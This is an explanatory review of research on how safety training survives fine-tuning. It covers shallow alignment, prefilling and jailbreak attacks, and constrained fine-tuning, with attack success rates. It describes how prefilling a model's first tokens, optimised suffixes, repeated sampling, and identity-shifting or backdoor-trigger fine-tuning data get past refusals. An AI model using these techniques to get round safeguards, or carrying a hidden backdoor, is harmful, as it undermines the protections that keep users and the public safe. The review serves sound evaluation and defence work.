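# Does safety preserved through fine-tuning hold up under jailbreaks and prefilling?

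## How refusal is tested and what direct requests leave untested

A large language model is a program that continues text. The companies that release such models train them to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. Many users then fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of their own task. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even if nobody intends it, and researchers have proposed many methods to prevent that. Their evidence is usually that the model still refuses a list of plainly worded harmful requests. Somebody who wants a harmful answer can try other approaches, and the way a model produces a response explains why these can succeed where a plain request fails.

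### Generation and training

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a request, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Each token's probability therefore depends on the request and all the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these probabilities. A refusal is also a sequence of tokens, and it tends to open with an apology or "I cannot".

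Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. They then use example answers written by people and ratings of the model's own answers to make it more likely to refuse harmful requests. In this report, "the original model" means this safety-trained model before anyone adapts it.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of requests and target answers from some task, such as school maths problems and their solutions. It adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the target answers more probable by minimising −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the request and yₜ is the token at position t of the answer. If the task data contain no harmful requests, no term in this sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse them.

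Protected fine-tuning adds a safeguard meant to preserve the model's refusals. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes several types of method. SafeLoRA restricts the weight changes from fine-tuning by projecting them onto a subspace computed from the aligned and unaligned versions of the model. Lisa limits how far the weights drift during training, and other methods mix safety examples into the task data. The paper's own method, PACT, constrains only the probabilities of a small set of tokens associated with refusing.

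### Why harmless data can weaken refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models for one pass over Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and then sent them 330 harmful requests. The share of requests that got the most harmful grade of answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The effect also appears in newer models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a substantial rise in harmfulness in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models after training on Dolly, another harmless instruction set, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) finds that training on maths problems alone is enough to raise harmfulness.

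Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training as new training overwrites it, or training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness. An experiment by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, narrows this down a little. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, but replaced the datasets' answers with the model's own. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers. This suggests that most of the damage comes from answers whose content or format is new to the model, rather than from fine-tuning itself.

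A third explanation is based on the fact that safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If the training data pair such requests with helpful answers, the model learns to answer them, and Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) find in *Safety Offset Learning* that this willingness to answer can carry over to requests that really are harmful. This could plausibly explain how harmless data make a model less safe, though they also report that common instruction sets cause comparatively modest damage.

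Fine-tuning does not always cause this damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets, for five passes each. Harmfulness generally rose in the first passes and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as harmful as they had started, and Qwen-3-4B, which had started with a high rate of harmful answers, ended up safer. If ordinary fine-tuning does no harm in a given setting, a protection method tested there will appear to work even if it has no effect.

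### Five kinds of test

The experiments differ in what the tester varies and in what access the tester needs.

| Test | What the tester varies | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing; the harmful request goes in plainly, in one message | Sending a message |
| Reworded request | The words, tense or format of the same request | Sending a message |
| Jailbreak prompt | The request, rewritten or extended so that a model that would refuse it answers | Sending a message; some methods need the model's weights to find the prompt |
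| Multi-turn pressure | The course of a conversation that works towards the harmful answer | Sending several messages in one conversation |
| Prefilling | The first tokens of the model's own response; the request can stay as it is | Control over the response: open weights, or an interface that lets the user begin it |

Of the five, prefilling needs the most access when the tester attacks through a company's interface, but almost none when the weights are public, since whoever runs the model controls the text it continues. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) notes that Anthropic's Claude also had an interface for prefilling at the time. A benchmark of prompts doesn't test prefilling. The jailbreak benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, for example, assumes an attacker who controls only the prompt and gets a single turn, so it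 covers neither prefilling nor multi-turn conversations (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*).

Papers use these labels more loosely than the table does. *DataShield* (2026) counts repeated interaction as a form of jailbreak. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) includes rewriting and translation among its eight jailbreak methods, which another paper might call rewording. *J-Anchor* (2026) separates prefilling from attacks that optimise a prompt. That distinction is worth keeping, although the two are related because many optimised prompts work by making a compliant opening more probable, and prefilling supplies that opening directly. To interpret a score, one therefore has to check what the tester varied.

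### Two probabilities behind one score

Take a harmful response and split it after its first token. The rule for token-by-token generation then gives

P(harmful response | request) = P(first token | request) × P(rest | request, first token).

Suppose safety training has pushed the first factor down to 0.001 but left the second at 0.9. The product is 0.0009, so the model gives the harmful response to a direct request 0.09% of the time and would look close to perfect on a benchmark of a few hundred requests. Prefilling the first token removes the first factor, so the model then gives the harmful response 90% of the time.

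A different model might have 0.03 for both factors, which also gives a product of 0.0009. Direct requests measure only the product, so no number of them could distinguish this model from the first. Under prefilling, it produces the harmful response 3% of the time.

Qi and colleagues (2024) use the limiting case to make the point, with a first factor of zero and a second factor of one. They argue that real safety training leans in that direction, changing mainly the first few tokens of a response, and call this shallow safety alignment. The split can also fall later, after the tenth token or the fortieth, in which case the second factor measures whether the model can still turn back from a harmful answer well under way. (The formula strictly concerns one particular response. A measured rate adds up many possible harmful responses with many possible openings, so the example is a simplification,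 but the sum has the same blind spot.)

If ordinary fine-tuning raises the first factor in the example from 0.001 to 0.3, harmful responses to direct requests rise from 0.09% to 27%, an easily noticed increase. A protection method that returns the first factor to 0.001 brings the rate back to 0.09%, and it can do so without changing the second factor, which may have been high from the beginning or may have risen during fine-tuning.

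Jailbreak prompts and multi-turn pressure are harder to interpret in these terms. They change the request or what comes before it, which changes both factors at once, so we can't tell from a successful attack which of the two failed. This is one reason prefilling is a useful test even for people who don't worry about it as an attack.

Repeating a request exploits the first factor. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For the model with a 0.09% success rate per attempt, this probability is about 8.6% for 100 attempts and 59% for 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues tested repeated sampling on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 50 unchanged harmful requests. The model judge had found no harmful answers to these requests in their main benchmark, but when they sampled 100 responses per request, it counted a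 success for half of the requests. Some of the sampled responses were incoherent or off topic, so the 50% is better read as a warning about relying on single samples than as the rate at which requests produce usable harmful answers.

### Benchmarks and judges

Papers usually summarize the results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. They use the term even for direct requests, which involve no attack. The safe rate is 100% minus the ASR.

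Five collections of requests recur in this literature:

- HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues (2023) built from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI, has 30 requests in each of 11 categories, and GPT-4 grades the responses from 1 to 5.
- AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, some of them near-duplicates, which is why Nguyen and colleagues worked with a subset of 50.
- HarmBench combines harmful requests with a standard procedure for running attacks and scoring them.
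- *JailbreakBench* (2024) stores the attack prompts themselves, so that others can reproduce a result, and compares attacks and defences on the same metrics.
- StrongREJECT, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), asks detailed questions with checkable answers and scores how useful the response is.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that 18% of the behaviours in JailbreakBench come from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition set, so good results on all three are less independent than they look. When testers send the requests from JailbreakBench or HarmBench without adding a jailbreak, the score measures only how the model handles direct requests, though the benchmark's name may suggest otherwise.

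Testing refusal requires a way to decide which responses count as harmful. Keyword matching, which takes little compute, counts a response as harmful if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. A model judge is a second language model that grades the response. Under the StrongREJECT rule, the judge records whether the response refuses (r = 1 if it does, 0 otherwise) and rates its specificity s and convincingness c from 1 to 5. The score is (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8. A refusal scores 0, as does a non-refusal rated 1 for both specificity and convincingness.

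The choice of scoring method can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, keyword matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while a Qwen3 judge following the StrongREJECT rule counted four (2.7%). Many of the replies only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful information. Model judges also make mistakes. Maple and colleagues found that theirs tended to label safe responses as unsafe.

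Fine-tuned models are especially hard for a judge to score, because fine-tuning can make a model less coherent as well as weaken its refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions and then asked them harmful ones. The models often replied with a single character, and Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these replies as unsafe. SafeLoRA reduced the incoherence for the Llama models on the same data, so part of the safety that such a method appears to preserve may be coherence. The choice of test set can also affect whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe. Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on maths was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, but less safe on requests from another collection, BeaverTails.

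A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero under every attack in the table above, so any safety score should be reported with a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest measures this with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Over-refusal is also a problem under attack, where a model can learn to reject whatever looks like a jailbreak, even when the content is harmless. Maple and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why three of the eight systems in their benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to plain requests.

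### The comparison that a claim of preserved safety needs

Safety can only be preserved relative to something. The claim needs three models, the original, the ordinarily fine-tuned and the protected one, and it needs each of them on direct requests and under attack. Papers on protection methods commonly report the three on direct requests. The cell most worth asking for is the original model under attack, as a pair of invented cases shows:

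| Model | ASR, direct requests | ASR, prefilling (case A) | ASR, prefilling (case B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 55% | 15% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Protected fine-tuning | 3% | 55% | 55% |

The protected model has the same scores in both cases. In case A, the method worked as claimed, and the original model was already weak under prefilling. In case B, fine-tuning removed most of the resistance to prefilling, and the method restored little of it, even though the direct score looks fine. If a paper reports only the bottom row, readers cannot tell which of these happened.

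Models can be vulnerable to jailbreaks before any fine-tuning. Maple and colleagues sent the same harmful requests to eight open-weight systems, first plainly and then inside jailbreak prompts, and the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap, and they treat baseline safety and robustness to jailbreaks as related but separate properties. Some models often comply even without a jailbreak. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complies with about 70% of plainly harmful requests. If a fine-tuned version of that model also has an attack success rate (ASR) of 70%, the fine-tuning may not have affected its safety.

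The three models also have to be tested under the same conditions. A prompt optimised against the original model may fail on a fine-tuned copy just because the copy has different weights, so *ASCENT* (2026), which proposes a protection method, runs each attack from scratch against every fine-tuned model, with the same harmful goals and settings. The system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, also affects the results. The unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 1.8% of requests under one system prompt and 5.5% under another, so Qi and colleagues (2023) used the same system prompt for the original and fine-tuned models.

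Chance also accounts for some of the differences. Fraser and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning run with five random seeds, and in the worst case the harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. If a protected model does five points worse than the original under attack, and each version was trained only once, the seed alone may explain the gap.

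## Llama 2 and Gemma: where in the response safety training acts

Under the two-factor formula, a model could refuse nearly every direct request while only its first token protects it. The main early evidence that real models work this way comes from the paper in which Qi and colleagues introduced the idea of shallow safety alignment, a June 2024 preprint published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They studied Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, whose safety training they considered the closest public equivalent to that of proprietary models. Both families' base models are also public, so one can compare a model before and after safety training. Unless noted otherwise, their tests use HEx-PHI, and a response counts as harmful only if it gets the judge's top grade of 5.

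### Refusal openings

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests, and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT began with "I am unable" for 96.7%. Openings this uniform suggest that safety training takes a shortcut. A base model's training text contains many refusals, and a reply that opens with an apology rarely goes on to comply, so safety training might only need to make that kind of opening likely.

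To test this, Qi and colleagues took the two base models and fixed the first words of their responses to a refusal.

| Fixed opening | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

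Fixing the first five words of the response cut the Llama base model's rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%. The safety-trained models, with no fixed opening, had rates of 0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma, so the best opening made the base models about as safe. The preprint by Qi and colleagues claimed that opening with "I cannot fulfill" makes a base model as safe as a safety-trained one. The published version rightly drops that sentence, since the Llama base model still gave harmful responses 5.4% of the time with that opening, compared with 0% for the safety-trained model.

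The experiment shows that the shortcut exists but can't show that safety training uses it, because a model that resisted harmful continuations at every position would probably also begin its response with an apology.

### KL divergence along a harmful answer

The next measurement compares the safety-trained model with its base model one token at a time. The KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the same text so far, is

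D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)],

where P is the safety-trained model, Q is the base model and the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the models agree exactly. For a feel of the scale, imagine a vocabulary of two tokens, one that refuses and one that complies. If the safety-trained model gives the refusing token a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.2, the divergence is about 1.54 (with natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.2, it is about 0.007.

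Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer all 330 requests to get harmful answers for the measurement. They then computed the divergence at every position in each answer, given the request and the preceding harmful tokens. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. A low value at the twentieth position means that the safety-trained model, nineteen tokens into a harmful answer, assigns almost the same next-token probabilities as a model with no safety training.

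KL divergence measures how much two models differ but does not measure which is safer, as Qi and colleagues point out. Earlier work they cite found the same fading outside safety, with the differences between base models and their instruction-trained versions shrinking as a response gets longer. Some of the peak at the start may therefore come from learning to open a reply the way an assistant does. The curve fits shallow alignment well, but a behavioural test is needed to show that the later tokens offer little protection.

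### Prefilling with parts of harmful answers

For that test, Qi and colleagues fixed the first k tokens of the response to the first k tokens of the harmful answer and let the model continue. They left the system prompt empty, which generally makes the attack more successful. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Prefilled tokens | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
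| ASR | 0% | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 47.9% |

The first five tokens account for almost three quarters of the peak, as one would expect from the KL curve. This is the most direct evidence in the paper because it measures harmful answers rather than differences in probability.

Attacks that make a different opening more likely, without prefilling the response, also succeed. Suffixes optimised to produce a compliant opening had an ASR of 36.5% on the same model. Varying the sampling settings and keeping the most harmful of the many outputs gave an ASR of 54.9%. Both results are compatible with shallow alignment but are weaker evidence for it than the prefilling results, because a suffix can also affect later tokens and repeated sampling raises the ASR of almost any model. Qi and colleagues don't claim that shallow alignment explains every vulnerability.

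### Why training concentrates on the opening

Safety training rarely shows a model the situation that prefilling creates. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts giving harmful instructions and then refuses halfway through. Training on ratings of the model's own responses has a similar gap. Once the model opens nearly every response to a harmful request with a refusal, its responses contain almost no harmful text further in to penalise.

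The training loss also helps explain why safety training acts mostly on the start of a response. For a target token with probability p, the loss is −log p, and its push on that token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.05, but gives the tenth token 0.95 once the first nine are in place. The push is then nineteen times as strong at the first token as at the tenth. The base model can already finish a refusal, so training mostly teaches it to start one.

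Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this into a theorem that covers training on example refusals and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They assume that after some position in the response, the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε. At the start of training, the gradient of these later probabilities is then below a constant times √(2ε), so it approaches zero as the model approaches certainty.

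They also checked the assumption on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose steeply over the first positions and then levelled off for both kinds of response. However, Lyu and colleagues describe probabilities of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary prose, while the proof assumes near-certainty. At 0.5, the push from training is still half of its maximum. The argument therefore explains why safety training acts much more strongly on the opening tokens, but it doesn't imply that the training has no effect on later ones.

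### What fine-tuning changes first

Fine-tuning on harmful answers reverses this process. The safety-trained model gives the first token of a harmful answer a very low probability, so the loss and the gradient are large at the positions that safety training changed most. The model gives later tokens a higher probability, so they contribute less to both.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, in batches of 64. The ASR on direct requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. By then the model had trained on each example about three or four times. The full 25 passes raised the ASR only to 88.9%, so almost all of the increase came in the first six steps.

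They then took the fine-tuned model's own responses to the HEx-PHI requests and computed how far it had moved from the original model at each token position. The first few tokens had shifted by far the most. The smaller shift at later tokens suggests that the original model, given the same harmful opening, would have continued in much the same way. If so, fine-tuning doesn't have to teach the model to be harmful throughout a response, because most of that behaviour was available as soon as the opening changed.

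Fine-tuning on harmless data produced a similar pattern for a different reason. Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to begin ordinary answers with a cheerful stock phrase, whereas the answers in a task dataset usually start with the content. This mismatch makes the gradients on the first tokens large. With Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, the ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in ten steps and then only to 25.5% after more than 600. With SQL Create Context, where the model turns questions into database queries, the ASR was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that the large early updates, which change how ordinary answers begin, also disturb how refusals begin.

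An appendix experiment supports this explanation better than the gradients do. When the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps, ordinary fine-tuning on Samsum gave an ASR of 3.8% instead of 23.4%, and on SQL Create Context 3.3% instead of 15.4%. The models learned their tasks equally well either way. The figures without the gradual start differ slightly from those above because they come from separate runs. The gradual start did not protect against fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, where the ASR was 89.4%.

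In these two cases, most of the damage from harmless data came from an abrupt start to training, and a gradual start, which is a standard setting, prevented it. A protection method compared with fine-tuning that lacks a gradual start may therefore owe part of its advantage to a weak baseline. The damage also depended on the model. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, which Qi and colleagues trained at a quarter of the learning rate, started at 1.8% and never went above 2.9% on Samsum, SQL Create Context or a set of maths problems.

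The findings suggested two remedies to them, which later sections take up: constraining the first tokens during fine-tuning, and training on recovery examples.

### How much protection the later tokens carry

With 40 tokens prefilled, 57.0% of Llama 2's responses counted as harmful and 43% did not. This shows some resistance beyond the opening, although probably less than the 43% suggests. The 43% includes responses graded 4 out of 5, so the share of actual refusals must be smaller. Even the base model, with no safety training and nothing prefilled, gave top-grade harmful answers to only 68.6% of the requests. Prefilling therefore brought Llama 2 most of the way to the base model's rate.

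The decline to about 48% at 80 and 160 tokens is harder to interpret, because the ASR alone can't distinguish between two explanations. The model might recognise a harmful answer more reliably when it sees more of the answer, or a long prefill may already contain much of the harmful material and leave less for the model to add.

The content of a prefill matters as well as its length. Qi and colleagues used the beginnings of real harmful answers, so at 40 tokens the model has a specific answer to continue. A short, generic phrase of agreement is a weaker test because it skips the refusal without supplying any content. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) compared generic phrases of agreement with ones that named the subject of the request, using six large models. The generic phrases succeeded for 19.6% of requests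 on average, and the specific ones for 47.1%. These models could often still refuse after agreeing in general terms, but did so less often when the opening had committed them to the topic, which suggests that refusal doesn't depend only on the opening words. Good results under a generic prefill therefore come from a much easier test than the one Llama 2 faced.

There is also evidence that models still represent harm internally after they have stopped refusing. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful responses. A linear classifier using the model's activations at that marker could tell harmful from harmless responses with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. The insertion also often made the model refuse. With it, Claude Sonnet 4, a proprietary model from Anthropic,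 returned to refusing more than 95% of the time, even after 500 prefilled tokens. So in a shallowly aligned model, the information that a response is harmful remains available deep into the response, but the model makes little use of it during ordinary generation.

Position may not be the whole explanation either. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and found that the model could continue with harmful text, even after refusing at length. A model with well-protected opening tokens would still be vulnerable to this. They conclude that the underlying problem is a tendency to continue whatever the most recent text has begun, and that prefilling the start of a response is one way to exploit it.

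### Newer models and other kinds of training

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and later KL measurements show different curves for different kinds of training. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) compared several methods on harmful requests. DPO and NPO, which learn from preferred or rejected answers, mainly changed the first few tokens, while supervised training with augmented data had a more even effect across the response. *FalseReject* (2025) repeated the measurement on newer small models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and found a more sustained divergence after training on its own data than in the companies' official versions. However, it used requests that invite over-refusal, so the result is only indirect evidence about harmful answers.

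Models that reason before they answer can depart further from the pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and reports that its divergence from the base model stays high through the reasoning and the final answer. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the conversation and then decides how to respond, and the divergence between its two trained versions peaks near the decision rather than at the first token. Both curves describe the papers' own methods, and a high KL divergence need not mean more safety. But they do show that divergence concentrates at the start only with particular kinds of training.

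Prefilling tests on models released after Llama 2 mostly confirm the weakness. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prefilled responses to 100 random AdvBench requests with harmful text, and the attack success rate rose markedly as the text got longer. In a larger experiment with 500 requests from three benchmarks, they also trained each model further on a mix of plain refusals of harmful requests and harmless conversations.

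| Model | Direct requests | Prefilling | Direct requests, after further refusal training | Prefilling, after further refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.4% | 86.8% | 0.2% | 82.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2% | 30.1% | 0.0% | 64.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 36.7% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

Mistral is the clearest case. The extra training cut its ASR on direct requests from 36.7% to zero but left its ASR under prefilling at 91.0%, so a benchmark of only direct requests would have shown a complete repair. Llama 2 became more vulnerable to prefilling even though its ASR on direct requests fell slightly. Gemma is the exception. It resisted fairly well both before and after the training, so safety training is not equally shallow in every model. The 30.1% for the unmodified Llama 2 is also well below the 42% to 57% that Qi and colleagues measured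 with prefills of 5 to 40 tokens, which shows how much ASR depends on the choice of prefills, requests and judge.

Zhang and colleagues tested much longer prefills, taken from harmful answers that averaged over 3,500 tokens. On AdvBench, 25 prefilled tokens cut the refusal rate from about 100% to below 10% for several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often at first, but its rate fell below 25% at 100 tokens. With 500 tokens prefilled, Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests across four benchmarks. These figures measure something different from the Llama 2 results, which look far better. Zhang and colleagues used keyword matching on the next 50 tokens, so a model that trailed off, changed the subject or refused after those 50 tokens would count as failing to refuse.

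Struppek and colleagues ran the broadest survey, testing 50 open-weight models from six providers, all in use at the start of 2026. They used 179 unambiguously harmful requests, most about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 23 kinds of prefill with five variants each. They counted a response as harmful only if two judge models both rated it substantially helpful for the harmful purpose.

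They looked most closely at six large models. With the most effective kind of prefill, the ASR was 74% for GLM-4.7 and above 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Instruct. It was about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers. If an attack on a request counts as successful when any kind of prefill works, the ASR approaches 100% for nearly all of the models and is 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

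The scoring rule raises these numbers. A kind of prefill counts as successful on a request if any of its five variants succeeds, so a 30% success rate per variant would appear as 83% if the variants were independent. The looser count allows 115 attempts per request, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of these requests, which means that most of its near-100% figure comes from weak refusal combined with many attempts. The other five models were more resistant without prefills, and for Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next, which refused direct requests most consistently, the increase is mainly an effect of prefilling.

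With reasoning models, an attacker also has to choose where to put the prefill. Struppek and colleagues put it at the start of the reasoning in most of the reasoning models they tested. The harmful material then tended to appear in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. They counted these responses as successful attacks because the reasoning was already detailed and well organised. A judge that read only the final answer would have recorded many of them as safe.

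GPT-OSS-120B resisted prefills in its reasoning, with an ASR of 25% even when one success in 115 attempts was enough to count. Prefills in the final answer had an ASR of at least 99%, but they also lowered the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 96.2% by between 10 and 54 percentage points, depending on the kind of prefill. Prefills written specifically for the model had an ASR of 92.2% and lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points. Such a loss may matter little for harmful requests that need recall more than reasoning, but the survey doesn't show how useful the answers were, since Struppek and colleagues relied on automated judges and didn't verify that the harmful information was correct.

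## Constrained fine-tuning: protecting the first five tokens

If fine-tuning damages safety mainly through the first few tokens of a response, limiting changes to those tokens might be enough to preserve safety while the rest of the response changes. Qi and colleagues built a training objective on this idea, both as a safeguard for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data and as a further test of shallow alignment. If constraining five tokens keeps a model refusing, its refusals must have depended heavily on those tokens.

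### The objective

Let P(yₜ) be the probability that the model in training gives to token t of the target answer, and P₀(yₜ) the probability that the original model gives it, both given the request and the preceding tokens of the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the sum of −log P(yₜ). Constrained fine-tuning instead minimises

−Σ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log [P(yₜ) / P₀(yₜ)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and βₜ is a positive number chosen for each position. When βₜ is close to zero, the term for that position behaves like the ordinary loss plus a constant. When βₜ is large, the term approaches 2 max(log P₀(yₜ) − log P(yₜ), 0), which is zero once the model gives the token at least its original probability. Training then has no reason to make the token any more probable than it was.

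The gradient shows what happens in between. At each position it equals the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning multiplied by a weight,

wₜ = 2σ(βₜΔₜ), with Δₜ = log P₀(yₜ) − log P(yₜ).

This is the same as 2 / (1 + (P/P₀)^βₜ), so the weight depends only on β and on how many times more probable the token has become. Suppose the original model gave a token a probability of 0.01. The weight then falls as training raises that probability:

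| Probability now | Weight at β = 2 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.0008 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

For the last row, Δ = log(0.01/0.5) ≈ −3.91. At β = 2, the weight is 2σ(−7.82) ≈ 0.0008, so the training example now has almost no effect on this token's probability. At β = 0.1, the weight is 2σ(−0.39) ≈ 0.81, and learning continues almost as in ordinary fine-tuning.

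Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens 2 to 5 and 0.1 for every later token. Fine-tuning's push to make a token more probable halves once its probability has risen ninefold for the first token, by 73% for tokens 2 to 5 and about 59,000-fold for later tokens. A harmful opening that starts with a probability of one in a million would still be very rare after a ninefold rise, so the looser setting on the first token need not weaken safety much.

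The constraint is softer than its name suggests. The weight is always positive, so the objective can stop raising a target token's probability but never pushes it back down. If the token has become less probable than it was, the weight rises above 1, towards a maximum of 2, and training restores the probability faster than usual. All positions also share the same model parameters, so what the model learns from later tokens can still change its predictions for the early ones.

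Qi and colleagues prove that, for very large β, the loss is lowest only when the two models agree exactly, because raising one token's probability means lowering another's. The proof assumes that every token in the vocabulary sometimes follows any given text in the training data. Real task data usually contain one answer per request, so the guarantee describes an ideal case.

They also derive the objective from reinforcement learning, where a model learns to maximise a reward. Here the penalty at position t is βₜ times the model's KL divergence from the original model, so a larger βₜ more strongly discourages departures from the original at that point in the response. The derivation assumes that the answers in the training data are at least as good as what the original model would have produced. That is reasonable for a customer's summaries, but the same assumption covers any harmful answers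 in the data, so only the penalty protects against them.

The method adds little computation. The original model's probabilities for the training answers never change, so one pass over the data before training is enough to store them. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the Samsum dialogue summaries took 910 seconds instead of 865, and the increase was below 7% on the other two harmless tasks.

### Results on direct requests

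Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on six sets of data. Three of them attack the model's safety:

- Harmful examples are 100 harmful requests with harmful answers.
- Identity shifting uses 100 examples that train the model to present itself as absolutely obedient and to open its answers with agreement.
- Backdoor poisoning combines 100 harmful requests that get refusals with 100 that contain a trigger phrase and get harmful answers. The model should learn to look safe until somebody uses the phrase.

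The other three are the harmless tasks from the previous section: Samsum, SQL Create Context and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Fine-tuning ran for 25 passes over the harmful examples and the identity data, and for three over each harmless set. The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI, averaged over three rounds.

| Training data | Llama 2: original | Llama 2: ordinary | Llama 2: constrained | Gemma: original | Gemma: ordinary | Gemma: constrained |
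|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.8% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% | 0% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, without trigger | 1.5% | 7.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% | 1.8% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Samsum | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| SQL Create Context | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
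| GSM8K | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

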